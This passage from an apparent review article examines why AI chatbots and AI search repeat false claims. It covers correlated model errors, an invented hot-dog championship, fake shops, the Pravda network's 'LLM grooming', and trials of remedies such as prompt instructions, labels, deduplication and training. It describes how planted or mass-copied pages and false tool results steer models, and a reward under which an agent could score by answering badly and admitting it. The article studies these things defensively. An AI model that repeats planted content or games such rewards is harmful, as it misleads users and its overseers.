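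All ten samples are based on the same page. Sampling again changes the random choice of tokens but not the evidence, so the samples are dependent in the same way as copied reports. If 30% of the pages were false and the model always repeated what it read, every answer would have zero entropy and 30% of the answers would be wrong. The ECE would be 0.30 and the AUROC 0.50, so agreement would not help a user find the errors.

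Comparing sampled answers can still reveal a conflict in the evidence if some answers follow one side and some follow the other. But when one side's claim is repeated, as in Kurfalı and Östling's experiment, the answers may all follow that side, so that comparing them doesn't reveal the conflict.

A model can also be consistently wrong without being shown a false document. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) strictly defines such "self-consistent errors". It takes the model's answer when the most probable token is always chosen, then draws 15 more samples with some randomness. The error is self-consistent if the first answer is wrong and all 15 samples have the same meaning as that answer. Neither self-consistency nor semantic entropy can flag these errors, because both methods rely on samples differing in meaning.

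*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on Fermi questions, which ask for a rough estimate of a quantity. The error in each estimate had a random part, which varied between samples, and a part that all the samples for that question shared. Once the analysis removed the shared part, the remaining errors in two samples from the same model had almost no correlation (between −0.010 and +0.032). Averaging more samples therefore reduces the random error but leaves the shared error in place.

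Training may make the samples more alike. Xie and colleagues argue that predicting ordinary text teaches a model to match the frequencies in its data, whereas reinforcement learning shifts probability toward whatever earns a slightly higher reward. Over many updates, the model can come to give an answer almost every time, even if that answer was only a little better than the alternatives. They say this makes detection by repeated sampling especially difficult. In their experiments with one model, further training on its own correct answers restored calibration that reinforcement learning had damaged, which fits their account. Most modern chatbots go through some reinforcement learning, so agreement between their samples may mean less than it did for earlier models.

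For this reason, stated confidence is sometimes better than agreement for picking out the right answer. Zhao and colleagues drew 16 answers per question from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A single answer was right 9.3% of the time, and at least one of the 16 was right for 38.3% of the questions. Choosing the answer with the highest stated confidence gave an accuracy of 24.6%. Choosing the most common answer did worse, even though each run could search for different pages, which made the answers less dependent on one another than samples from a fixed context.

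### Agreement between models

Asking different models may not solve the problem, because they can make the same mistakes despite having different parameters and sometimes different training data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found this even in two apparently unrelated models, one from Google and one from Writer, another AI company. In a large collection of benchmark results, both were wrong on about 22% of the questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Neither company has publicly stated any connection between the two models. Across the models studied, features such as accuracy and a common developer explained between 34% and 62% of the variation in how often models made the same errors, leaving much of it unexplained.

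Numerical estimates have the same problem. *Shared Item-Level Error* compared 15 models on the same questions and found an average correlation of 0.827 between their errors. A few questions with enormous answers inflated that figure, and measures that limit their influence gave 0.60 to 0.69. By Clemen and Winkler's formula, 15 estimates with a correlation in that lower range carry about as much information as 1.4 to 1.6 independent ones. Removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers made little difference, although mistakes in the answer key would make all the models appear wrong in the same direction. Models from the same family did not share noticeably more errors than models from different families, so choosing models from different developers would not have helped much here.

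Well-known models also make similar forecasting errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.771. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the same formula, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 would be equivalent to about 2.1.

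This comparison may overstate how many mistakes the models share. If error means the difference between a forecast and what happened, two sensible forecasters who both give an unpredictable event a 50% chance will have identical errors whether or not it happens. Some of the correlation is therefore due to chance in the events, not to faults in the models. This would also apply to people answering the same questions, but the human range comes from earlier work and may reflect easier or harder questions.

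*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors affect voting. Models that answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the correct answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote missed some of these because too many models chose the same tempting wrong option. A simple vote also counts weak models as much as strong ones, which may explain part of the gap between the vote and the best model.

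A shared document creates the same problem even if the models have nothing else in common. Suppose five agents each have a 70% chance of being right. If their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. If all five rely on one page that has a 70% chance of being right, the majority will be right only 70% of the time, and the agents will be unanimous whether the page is right or wrong.

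Discussion can make this worse by turning one agent's mistake into several votes. Agents sometimes accept a sub-agent's false claim, as in Yang and colleagues' tests, and agents built on the same model tend to find the same errors plausible. If one agent in a group of five makes a mistake and persuades two others, the wrong answer goes from one vote before the discussion to a majority of three afterwards, even though only one agent reached it from the evidence.

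## Observations of chatbots and AI search in public use

In the experiments so far, the researchers usually knew what each model had read. People who test ChatGPT or Google's AI search from outside see only the question, the answer and any links. Their tests are less exact, but they show how these systems respond to documents from the open web, some of which are meant to deceive.

A false claim can reach the public through an AI answer in two ways. It may appear on a single page about a subject nobody else has covered (a gap called a data void), so the search has nothing better to return. Or it may appear on many pages that agree because they copy one another. One accurate article might be enough to correct a lone page, but it could get lost among thousands of copies.

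### An invented hot-dog championship

In February 2026, the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain tested how little it takes to exploit a data void. He explains in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that a search-optimization specialist had told him companies were changing chatbots' answers just by publishing blog posts. Germain wrote an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" and posted it on his personal website, which gets little traffic.

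Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that the work took about 20 minutes. Germain ranked himself first, with 7.5 hot dogs at the made-up 2026 South Dakota Hot Dog International. The others he ranked were invented reporters and real ones who had given permission.

Within 24 hours, Google's Gemini app and AI Overviews, the summaries Google puts above its search results, were repeating the claim almost word for word. ChatGPT repeated it too. Infobae's *Engañan a Gemini y ChatGPT para que den información falsa* (2026) reports that the systems cited Germain's page as a reliable source without independent confirmation. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat the claim. Infobae says it identified the page as something that might be a joke, but Gizmodo says it may just have been slower to pick the page up.

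Like the supplement maker's own pages, Germain's ranking of himself was almost worthless as evidence. A careful answer would at least have attributed the claim to him.

Google and OpenAI both acknowledged to the BBC that their tools make mistakes. Google said its filters keep 99% of results free of spam, and OpenAI said it works to detect and stop attempts at manipulation. Google's figure is an average over all searches, so it is weak evidence about rarely searched subjects, where a single page has the most influence.

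The answers soon changed. When Gizmodo repeated the question, no prominent tech journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating, according to Google's summary. ChatGPT gave a hypothetical ranking and, when questioned further, traced the story to a single misleading or humorous source. The companies may have intervened, but by then news coverage of the hoax had also supplied sources on a topic that had lacked them.

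Attempts to repeat the trick had mixed results. Germain published a second article, about traffic police who excel at hula-hooping, and his interviewer at Scientific American found its invented officers in an AI Overview. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider wrote a rival hot-dog article that put herself first, but the AI tool she was trying to fool still named Germain. He thinks his claim, which began on one page, had an advantage because his BBC report and several blog posts had repeated it, even though the BBC report said it was false.

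Google changed the wording of its spam policy on 15 May, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026), which notes that the change applied existing rules instead of adding new ones. The policy's definition of spam now includes "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search", as quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google*. Jurnalul's *Cum faci AI-ul să mintă* presents the change as a response to criticism after Germain's test. The new wording makes clear that Google may act against pages that attempt this manipulation, but Google still has to find them.

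### Self-promotion, fraud and fake shops

Companies had been doing the same thing for money. Gizmodo repeats some of Germain's examples, including a maker of cannabis gummies that got AI tools to describe its products as free from side effects. When asked about the best hair transplant clinics in Turkey, AI tools gave answers taken from press releases. Germain also mentions a study of requests for the best product of a given kind. In about 44% of cases, ChatGPT cited a blog post in which a company had ranked itself first.

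The trick may also have been used in a crime. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Dupré, 2026) reports an FBI allegation that an Oregon man used AI Overviews to convince women that he was a professional football player. He and a partner allegedly took $1.3 million from dozens of them.

AI products differ in how easily a made-up business fools them. Ahrefs' *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results* describes a test using questions about an invented brand, Xarumei. Some questions assumed events that had never happened. Perplexity failed on about 40% of the questions and confused the brand with the phone maker Xiaomi, while two versions of ChatGPT answered 53 or 54 of 56 correctly. Yet ConsumerAffairs' *AI can recommend fake companies just as confidently as real ones* (2026) reports a test in which models recommended a fictional company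 in up to 100% of runs. Ahrefs sells search-optimization tools and a marketing agency ran the other test, so both have an interest in showing that online publicity affects AI answers.

The brand-protection company Podqi ran a much larger test in September 2026. It asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity five questions about each of 151 brands, such as where to buy the brand and whether it had regional websites. Podqi analyzed 6,795 answers, about three from each chatbot for every question and brand. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* that 15% of Perplexity's answers showed a risky site, compared with 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's.

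According to unwire.hk's *AI 購物搜尋推薦假網店 研究發現有問題網站比例近一成* (2026), Podqi checked 4,437 domains and classed 718 as risky. It suspected 351 of being fake shops, and the other 367 were dead addresses that someone could register again later. The rates count every answer that named a risky site, including the 9% of those answers that warned against it. Another 57% presented the site as a place to shop, and 34% listed it without comment. About 5% of all answers therefore recommended a risky site, and some of those sites were dead.

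The results fit the idea of a data void. Clubic's *Chatbots IA : 1 fois sur 10, ils vous montrent un site frauduleux* reports that risky sites appeared in 16% of answers about regional websites but 6% of answers about where to buy a brand. They appeared about half as often for large brands as for small ones. Around 40 brands had no regional shop, so the right answer was that no such site existed, and few pages are likely to include that information. A fake shop can put the brand and the country in its address, as 36% of the risky sites in these answers did. The site then closely matches the question, and in the laboratory a close match influenced models more than signs of quality did.

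Podqi sells protection against counterfeits, and one of its clients was among the brands. Infobae's *Los chatbots de IA recomendaron tiendas falsas* (2026) describes an earlier test by a company called Searchable, with more than 72,000 questions about British retailers. Searchable found links that were dead, copied or led to a different business in 10% of Perplexity's answers, 5% of Gemini's and 4% of ChatGPT's. Perplexity did worst in both tests, but Gemini and ChatGPT ranked in the opposite order, so neither test is good evidence of which of those two is safer.

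TechSpot reports that ChatGPT linked customers to fake shops posing as two British retailers, Russell & Bromley and Dunelm. The fake shops take orders, deliver nothing and steal payment details. OpenAI said it had removed the fake Russell & Bromley shops from its search index.

### The Pravda network

The best-known example of mass copying is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Russian websites unrelated to the newspaper *Pravda*. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the sites only republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of harm involving AI, the network targets 49 countries in dozens of languages and published 3.6 million articles in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day.

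One reason to think the network targets AI systems is that it seems to have few human readers. The Decoder cites an estimate of fewer than 1,000 daily visitors for one of the network's sites. In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, warned that the network appeared to be aimed at chatbots instead of people. It called the tactic "LLM grooming", which means flooding the web with text in the hope that language models will learn it or find it in searches. The group's article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, refers more cautiously to "potential intent". Copying and machine translation are cheap, so a publisher might also produce unread pages to impress its funders.

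Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a newer case in which the intent is clearer. A fake American think tank's website published a hundred unsigned reports in nine days, 73 of them within two days. An advertising firm had created the site and received nearly a million dollars from the Israeli government through subcontracts. The *Guardian* called it an effort to prime chatbots to make pro-Israel arguments. Evidence of intent does not show whether such an effort changes any answers.

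NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the Pravda network and reported in March 2025 that they repeated the false claims in 33% of their answers. In 2024, it had found a similar rate for another Russian network, made up of 167 fake local news sites. Of the 570 answers in that audit, 152 stated the false claim outright and 29 repeated it with a disclaimer, a total of 32%. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the failure rate on false news claims in general rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025.

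### Data voids or manipulation

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reached a very different conclusion in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. On 22 April 2025, they put 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2, using four instances of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. 34 answers (8%) cited a Pravda site, and only four of those used it to support a false claim.

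They chose three kinds of prompts to find out when these citations occur. The table shows the results, with 32 answers for each prompt.

| Kind of prompt | Prompts | Answers | Answers that cited a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims that major news outlets had widely debunked | 3 | 96 | 0 |
| Prompts from NewsGuard's report | 5 | 160 | 14 |
| Narrow claims that closely matched Pravda stories | 5 | 160 | 20 |

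The Pravda network's sites appeared only for narrow questions that reputable outlets had hardly covered, such as details of supposed biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. Alyukov and colleagues argue that if the network had broadly corrupted the chatbots, its sites would have appeared for all kinds of prompt. They conclude that the chatbots cited Pravda because they found little else.

This is fairly good evidence that the number of copies alone does not push reputable coverage out of search results. But only three prompts concerned widely debunked claims, and almost all the citations came from Copilot. The 34 citations would amount to about a third of Copilot's 104 answers, so the 8% average combines one product that cited the network often with others that rarely or never did.

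The study is much weaker evidence about training data. A chatbot that learned a false claim in training could repeat it without citing anything, and 17 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim did so without using a Pravda link. Gemini, which did not cite the network, gave 14 of the 21. Those answers could have come from training or other web pages, or the chatbots could have made them up. Alyukov and colleagues say they cannot rule out that last possibility, but consider it unlikely because several chatbots made the same mistakes. However, earlier tests of correlated errors showed that different models often make the same mistake without drawing on a common document.

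The two explanations also overlap. Lawfare argues that copying a story across fringe sites is a way to exploit a data void, because the copies then dominate the few results a search can find. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, likewise describes "LLM grooming" as an attempt to target data voids. Alyukov and colleagues reply that a network with this plan would concentrate on obscure subjects, whereas Pravda translates everything it can get. Their objection concerns the owners' intent, which doesn't change the effect on a user who asks an obscure question.

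Better evidence that many agreeing pages influence models comes from state control of the press. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) cites a study in *Nature* in which models described China's government and leaders more favorably when asked in Chinese than in English. The researchers found the same pattern for other countries with little media freedom. A government that controls most of a country's news can shape much of what models read in its language, which a network of copied websites cannot do in English. According to the researchers, the Chinese government's control of the media seems to have given it some influence over answers in Chinese.

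### Newer chatbots and new fact-checks

NPR and NewsGuard tested newer chatbots in mid-July 2026. They took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025 and wrote two questions about each. One question was neutral and the other assumed the story was true, such as asking why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The researchers put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access.

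On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. NPR counted an answer as a debunking if it challenged the claim at the start, analyzed the claim or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. It classed answers that met only some of these conditions as "muddled", a form of failure.

To compare the chatbots with ordinary search, NPR counted only the worst failures, in which nothing challenged the false story. A search engine failed only if every relevant link on its first page repeated the story uncritically. The chatbots still failed less often. The AI summaries above search results did worse than both. Google's summaries debunked the false stories most of the time, while Microsoft Bing's usually did not.

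In some answers, the chatbot recognized that the claims it found had a common origin. When the researchers asked how many people had signed a Taiwanese petition against the president, ChatGPT pointed out that the figures seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. However, state-aligned sources appeared more often in the answers where Claude failed. The sources may have misled it, or the hardest questions may have been those with few good sources. NPR also cites a working paper by Morgan Wack, a researcher on political persuasion, which found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when doubtful sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce.

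Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, came closer to testing what happens when someone fills a data void. From February 2026, its staff asked ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models about each claim just before publishing a fact-check, then again afterwards. In the first five months, they recorded 39 major errors, 33 of them before publication. Most involved images and video, such as an AI-generated picture of a plane window that most of the models labelled as real.

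After Full Fact published its articles, every model that had been wrong about the plane window answered correctly, and several corrected answers on other claims cited the articles. But Full Fact also recorded six errors after publication, five of which had persisted from before. In the sixth, Grok's answer corrected an invented quotation attributed to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but wrongly stated that he was not the mayor.

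Full Fact doesn't give the total number of questions, so the 39 errors can't be converted into a failure rate. OpenAI and Google objected that the testers had used the companies' developer interfaces instead of the ordinary chatbots, and Google added that some of the models were out of date. Google also said that Gemini's website consistently debunked the same claims in a later test. Full Fact's articles were online by then, so the later test doesn't show how Gemini would have answered before they were published.

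### Machine-written pages in the results

NewsGuard's 2024 audit also shows that claims published on machine-written pages can appear in chatbots' answers. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the 167 sites in that network used AI to generate their content. The sites had names such as the *Boston Times*, and the chatbots did not identify them as propaganda. But the stories had also spread through other news sites and social networks, so an answer that repeated one may not have come from a machine-written page.

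The audit also does not measure how often AI search cites machine-written text in general, because NewsGuard drew every question from stories on these sites. The supply of such text is growing, and NPR notes that at least one pro-Kremlin site now uses AI to publish more. Source bias could also help these pages rank higher in search, but the evidence for that bias comes from research models, and commercial search engines use many other signals as well.

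### How certain the answers sounded

Columbia Journalism Review's *We compared eight AI search engines* criticizes the tools for answering in an authoritative tone that makes right and wrong answers hard to tell apart. Podqi similarly found that only 9% of the answers with a risky site contained a warning, with rates ranging from 24% for ChatGPT to 2% for Perplexity. Even a warning may not help, since ChatGPT cautioned that fake Birkenstocks were common and then cited a dead domain with the brand's name in it as a source.

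Chatbots can also give a caveat too late. Meta AI told NPR's testers that the French magazine *Le Point* had reported on thousands of Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France. The magazine had published no such story, but pro-Russian sites had spread a video that imitated its branding. Meta AI didn't mention until the sixth paragraph of its answer that it could find no official confirmation.

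A cautious answer can also mislead by treating a fabricated story as one side of an open dispute. In the study by Alyukov and colleagues, about a third of the answers that cited Pravda without endorsing the false claim presented its sites as part of a set of "conflicting reports". None of these tests varied how many pages made the same claim, so they can't show whether agreement made the chatbots sound surer.

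### Why the failure rates differ

The table compares five of the tests. Some of the difference between their failure rates comes from what each counted as a failure.

| Test | Answers | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, 2024 | 570 | Repeating a false claim, with or without a disclaimer | 32% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 416 | Supporting a false claim | 5% |
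| NPR, July 2026 | 180 | Anything short of a full debunking | About 25% |
| Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail* | Seven Chinese chatbots | Failing to debunk a pro-China claim, including by declining to answer | 53% |
| Podqi, September 2026 | 6,795 | Showing a risky shop, even with a warning | 9% |

The Chinese chatbots' figure is more than twice the 24% for ten Western chatbots in the same audit. NewsGuard found that this was mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer, which leaves users uninformed but doesn't tell them anything false.

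The wording of the questions matters just as much. In FDD's *Surveying Foreign Influence in AI Tools* (2026), a panel transcript, a speaker describes tests in which AI tools cited Russian state media more often as the questions went from neutral to malicious. Testers choose prompts likely to cause errors because ordinary ones would reveal few. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but the resulting error rate does not measure how often ordinary users get false answers. Alyukov and colleagues also criticize NewsGuard for using obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters and for not publishing the full set, so others cannot judge how unusual the prompts were.

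Google made a similar objection to NPR's test, calling the questions "rare" and unrepresentative. This is probably true, but a rare question can still matter if a deceiver gives someone a reason to ask it. For example, a woman might well look up the football career of an unknown man who is courting her, even though few other people would.

Results also go out of date quickly. Microsoft's search engine stopped producing AI summaries for the failed questions that NPR had shown the company, and Google said it had updated some of its answers. A company can fix its answers to a published test without fixing the underlying weakness, so repeating the same questions later may exaggerate its progress. New questions avoid this problem, but any change in the failure rate may then be due to the questions.

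The same chatbot can answer the same question differently, even at a single moment. When Alyukov and colleagues compared instances of the same chatbot, Gemini's answers differed on whether to support a false claim in 17% of cases, compared with 3% to 4% for the other three chatbots. In the test of fictional companies, about half of the recommended brands changed when the researchers repeated the question. A screenshot of one wrong answer shows that the error is possible, but not how often it occurs.

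The cause of an error is the hardest thing to establish from outside. An answer that repeats a planted claim might come from training, from the search ranking, or from the way the model weighed the pages it received. The links don't settle the question, since research from Washington University in St. Louis, cited by NPR, found that about one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews had no support in the sources they cited. Germain's test is an exception. He had invented the championship only a day earlier and nobody else had written about it, so the chatbots must have taken it from his page. A tester can't trace a claim this way when it appears on thousands of sites. To find out whether the copies mattered, the tester would have to see what the search returned and run the same model again without the copies.

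## Trials of remedies

People who build search systems can change what a chatbot reads, which outside testers can't. They can add instructions to the prompt, clean up the documents before the model reads them, or train the model to respond differently. Most trials of these remedies used small models. The more useful trials also measured how models responded when the sources were right, because a model that rejects everything it reads avoids repeating false claims but also rejects true ones.

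### Instructions in the prompt

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to disregard repetition. Schuster and colleagues had found that a second copy of a table could outweigh the difference between a government agency and an anonymous user as sources, so they added two sentences to their prompt. They first asked the model to identify the sources for each option and assess their credibility, and then wrote, "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice."

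The models then moved back toward the more credible source, but usually not enough to restore the ranking they had shown without repetition. The instruction worked better against two copies from one user than against one copy from each of two users. This difference is appropriate because a second user, unlike a second copy from the same user, might add new information.

Yang and colleagues tried three instructions on six of the models that had adopted false tool results. One told the agent to compare the results with its own knowledge, another to check conflicting results with further tool calls, and the third to report conflicts to the user. The table shows the agents' accuracy when the results were correct and how often they adopted plausible but false results, both in percent.

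| Tool and measure | No added instruction | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search, accuracy | 94.2 | 90.9 | 94.2 | 93.3 |
| Web search, adoption | 75.4 | 67.6 | 70.0 | 72.0 |
| Sub-agent, accuracy | 68.1 | 63.7 | 69.9 | 66.4 |
| Sub-agent, adoption | 39.0 | 29.3 | 35.2 | 38.0 |
| Code executor, accuracy | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Code executor, adoption | 40.2 | 31.2 | 30.4 | 38.6 |

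The instruction to compare had the largest effect on search, but it also made agents doubt correct results. It stopped agents from adopting 7.8 of every hundred false results and lost 3.3 right answers for every hundred correct results. Even if every prevented adoption became a right answer, the instruction would increase the number of right answers only if more than about 30% of searches returned false results.

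The instruction to verify reduced adoption less in search but did not lower accuracy, so Yang and colleagues recommend it as a starting point. It had little chance of working in their test, because further searches returned the same false answer and rerunning a program returned the same wrong number. On the real web, another search might find a page that contradicts the false claim, or it might find more copies of the claim, which would look like confirmation.

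The adoption rate is a poor measure of how well agents follow the instruction to disclose. An agent could follow it perfectly by giving the false value with a clear warning, and that answer might still count as an adoption.

### Reliability labels

Search providers could also label their results. Yang and colleagues attached labels to false search results and told the same six models to consider the labels. The average adoption rate was 75.4% with no labels, 70.3% when the label gave the reliability as "Low", and 74.9% when it was "High". Numerical ratings had a similar but weaker effect, with 71.5% adoption at a reliability of 0.10 and 73.7% at 0.95. The choice of named source made even less difference. The adoption rate was 71.1% for results labelled as coming from X and 72.2% for those labelled as coming from Reuters.

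The instruction itself caused part of the drop. GPT-OSS-20B adopted 81.4% of the false results without labels but only 74.6% when they were labeled highly reliable, which should have raised the rate. Comparing "High" with "Low" avoids this problem because both conditions had the same instruction. Models adopted false results marked "Low" less often than those marked "High", by 4.6 points on average, and the rate was lower for all six models.

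A label is only useful if whoever assigns it knows how reliable the result is. The experimenters knew that every result in this test was false, but a search provider would have to estimate each result's reliability and would sometimes be wrong. Because the test included no correct results, it doesn't show how many right answers a model would miss if correct results were mistakenly labelled "Low".

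### Removing copies, tracing origins and finding dissent

One remedy for repetition is to delete duplicates before the model reads them. This would have removed the effect of repetition in Schuster and colleagues' experiment, since deleting the second table restores the original prompt. But Schuster and colleagues point out that duplicates are much harder to remove from a realistic search system, and that it would be wrong to remove them without regard to their sources. If a ministry and an anonymous account publish the same text, software that keeps only the account's copy loses the evidence that the ministry published it, which is the best reason to believe it.

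Software can easily find exact copies, and it can find edited ones by looking for shared runs of words. The sentence "The supplement shortened colds by two days in a trial of adults" has 12 words and therefore eight overlapping runs of five. If an editor cuts the last two words, six of the eight remain, so the match is obvious. But a language model might rewrite the sentence as "In a trial, adults who took the pills got over colds two days sooner", which makes the same claim but shares no run of five words with the original. This is why the detector that Metales and colleagues tested on news articles missed the ones a machine had reworded.

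Matching texts by meaning would catch paraphrases, but it would also catch independent confirmation. Two laboratories that separately find the same result will publish articles with much the same meaning, and deleting one would remove real evidence. Software therefore has to look for signs of where a text came from, such as a credited news agency, a shared owner or a reference to the same trial.

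After software finds that sources share an origin, it still has to present that information in a way the model uses. A written note is unreliable. In tests by Metales and colleagues, one had little effect on two small models and made Gemini 2.5 Pro overcorrect.

Merging the copies, so that the system shows the text once and lists everyone who published it, looks more promising. Schuster and colleagues indirectly tested this in a version of their experiment where two social media users shared a single table. Those two names swayed the models far less than two separate copies did. However, the experimenters already knew which tables were identical, so they tested only the presentation, not the harder job of finding the copies.

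A system can also search for pages that disagree. Several of the earlier experiments suggest that such pages help models that have them. Repetition had less effect in Naphade's test when the context already contained an opposing passage, and the agents that Tao and Yin tested usually recovered when a second tool result was correct. The experimenters supplied the opposing evidence in both cases, but a search system has to find it, which is difficult when few reliable pages exist or when the false page is worded much more like the question.

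Dissent found by searching for it is also weaker evidence than dissent that turns up in an ordinary search. The web contains a denial of almost everything, including the Moon landings. If a search for denials would succeed whether or not the claim is true, finding one has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should barely change the answer. A model that gave every denial as much weight as the supporting sources would present settled facts as open disputes. The answer should depend on the quality of the best dissenting page, which the model still has to judge.

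### Training a model to ignore a repeated table

Schuster and colleagues also trained Gemma-3-4B, one of their smallest models, to answer as if a repeated table had appeared only once. Their method uses two versions of the model. The teacher is the original, which stays fixed, and the student starts as a copy of it and changes during training. For each pair of conflicting tables, the teacher reads the prompt without repetition, while the student reads it both with and without an extra copy of one table. The training then reduces this loss:

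loss = 0.2 × D(teacher, no copy ‖ student, no copy) + 0.8 × D(teacher, no copy ‖ student, extra copy)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

D(P ‖ Q) = P(A) ln [P(A) / Q(A)] + P(B) ln [P(B) / Q(B)]

If the teacher gives option A a probability of 0.70 and an extra copy of the other table lowers the student's probability to 0.40, the divergence is 0.18. If the student stays at 0.68, the divergence is 0.001. The second term of the loss penalizes the student for changing its answer when a table is repeated. The first term keeps the student's other answers close to the teacher's, so that the student can't lower the second term by, for example, giving every option 50%.

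The training data consisted of 1,500 conflicts about 12 invented entities, with newspapers and private individuals as sources. The tests used the other 361 entities and two kinds of source absent from training, government agencies and social media users. After the main training, the student trained for 200 more steps on the first term alone, to recover more of the original preferences. The table gives results in points, averaged over seven training runs.

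| Government table compared with | Preference for government, before | After | Shift caused by repetition, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A table with no source | 29.6 | 21.5 | 45.9 | 9.55 |
| A social media user's table | 3.4 | 9.1 | 33.2 | 7.2 |

Training reduced the effect of repetition by 79.2% in the first comparison and 78.3% in the second. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source in the first comparison, and that preference grew in the second. Subtracting the effect of repetition from this preference shows which table the model favored when the non-government table was repeated. Before training, it favored the repeated table by about 16 points in the first comparison and 30 in the second. After training, it favored the government's table by about 12 points in the first and 2 in the second.

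These results overstate the effect of training alone, because the trained model was also prompted to consider the credibility of its sources, while the original model used for comparison was not. Copies on the web are rarely identical tables, and Schuster and colleagues say they don't know whether the method works in more realistic settings or on other kinds of conflict.

Another problem is that the student trained on many extra tables, none of which deserved any weight. After training, the model's preferences differed less between cases where two users each supplied a table and cases where they shared one. This is correct if the second user copied the first, but not if each of them checked the facts.

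### Training agents to resist false results

Training worked less well against false tool results. Yang and colleagues tried several standard methods on Qwen3-30B, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-4-31B, using factual questions with synthetic search results. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate successful runs, and one version included runs in which the model had resisted a false result. Direct preference optimization (DPO) shows the model two responses to the same false result and trains it to prefer the one in which the model resisted. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) generates several responses to a question and reinforces those with above-average rewards, which here were based on correct answers.

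Only DPO reduced adoption in all three models. Its largest effect was in Qwen3-30B, where adoption fell from 83.1% to 78.4% and accuracy on correct results fell by 1.7 points. Imitating successful resistance backfired in two models. In GPT-OSS-20B, it raised adoption from 68.8% to 78.6% and lowered accuracy on correct results from 94.5% to 85.6%. GRPO largely preserved accuracy but increased adoption in two of the three models.

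One likely reason these results differ from those of Schuster and colleagues is that a repeated table is visible in the prompt, so a model can learn a general rule for it. A well-made false search result looks just like a true one. When no other result contradicts it, the model can reject it only if it has already learned the answer, and a few thousand training examples can't supply the answers to new questions.

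The code executor is a better case, because the model can often do the calculation itself. Yang and colleagues found that a simple classifier could distinguish correct from altered outputs almost perfectly from the model's internal activations, with AUROCs of 0.993 or higher in all three models. The classifier may have relied partly on traces of the alteration, such as decimals in what should have been a whole number. They then used activation steering, adding a multiple of the average difference in activations between correct and altered outputs while the model was writing. At a moderate strength, this made Qwen3-30B adopt fewer errors and answer more accurately, without harming its answers when the output was correct. The accuracy gains in the other two models were small. At the strongest setting, all three lost accuracy even on correct outputs.

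### Rewards for accurate confidence

If a model can't avoid every false source, it could at least state lower confidence when it is likely to be wrong. Xuan and colleagues trained search agents for this with GRPO. The agents gave an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1, and the reward depended on both. The first version subtracts a Brier score from the usual reward for a right answer:

reward = 1 − λ(1 − q)² if right, and −λq² if wrong

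The weight λ controls how much confidence matters. With λ = 1, the plain Brier reward, a right answer and a wrong answer both get a reward of 0 if the agent gives them zero confidence. An agent can therefore avoid any penalty by answering badly and admitting it. Xuan and colleagues designed a margin-separated reward to prevent this:

reward = 1 + β₁[1 − (1 − q)²] if right, and −β₂q² if wrong

Here β₁ and β₂ are positive weights. At zero confidence, a right answer now scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0, so even the least confident right answer scores higher than any wrong one.

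The difference is greatest on hard questions. Suppose an agent has a probability *p* of being right and states *p* as its confidence. Its expected reward is p² under the plain Brier reward and p + βp² under the new one, if both weights equal β. With a 20% chance of being right, the agent can expect only 0.04 for trying under the plain reward, but at least 0.20 under the new one. Stating *p* is also the best strategy when the weights are equal, but when they differ, the best confidence is β₁p / [β₁p + β₂(1 − p)]. If β₂ were twice β₁, for example, an agent with an even chance of being right would do best to state 33%.

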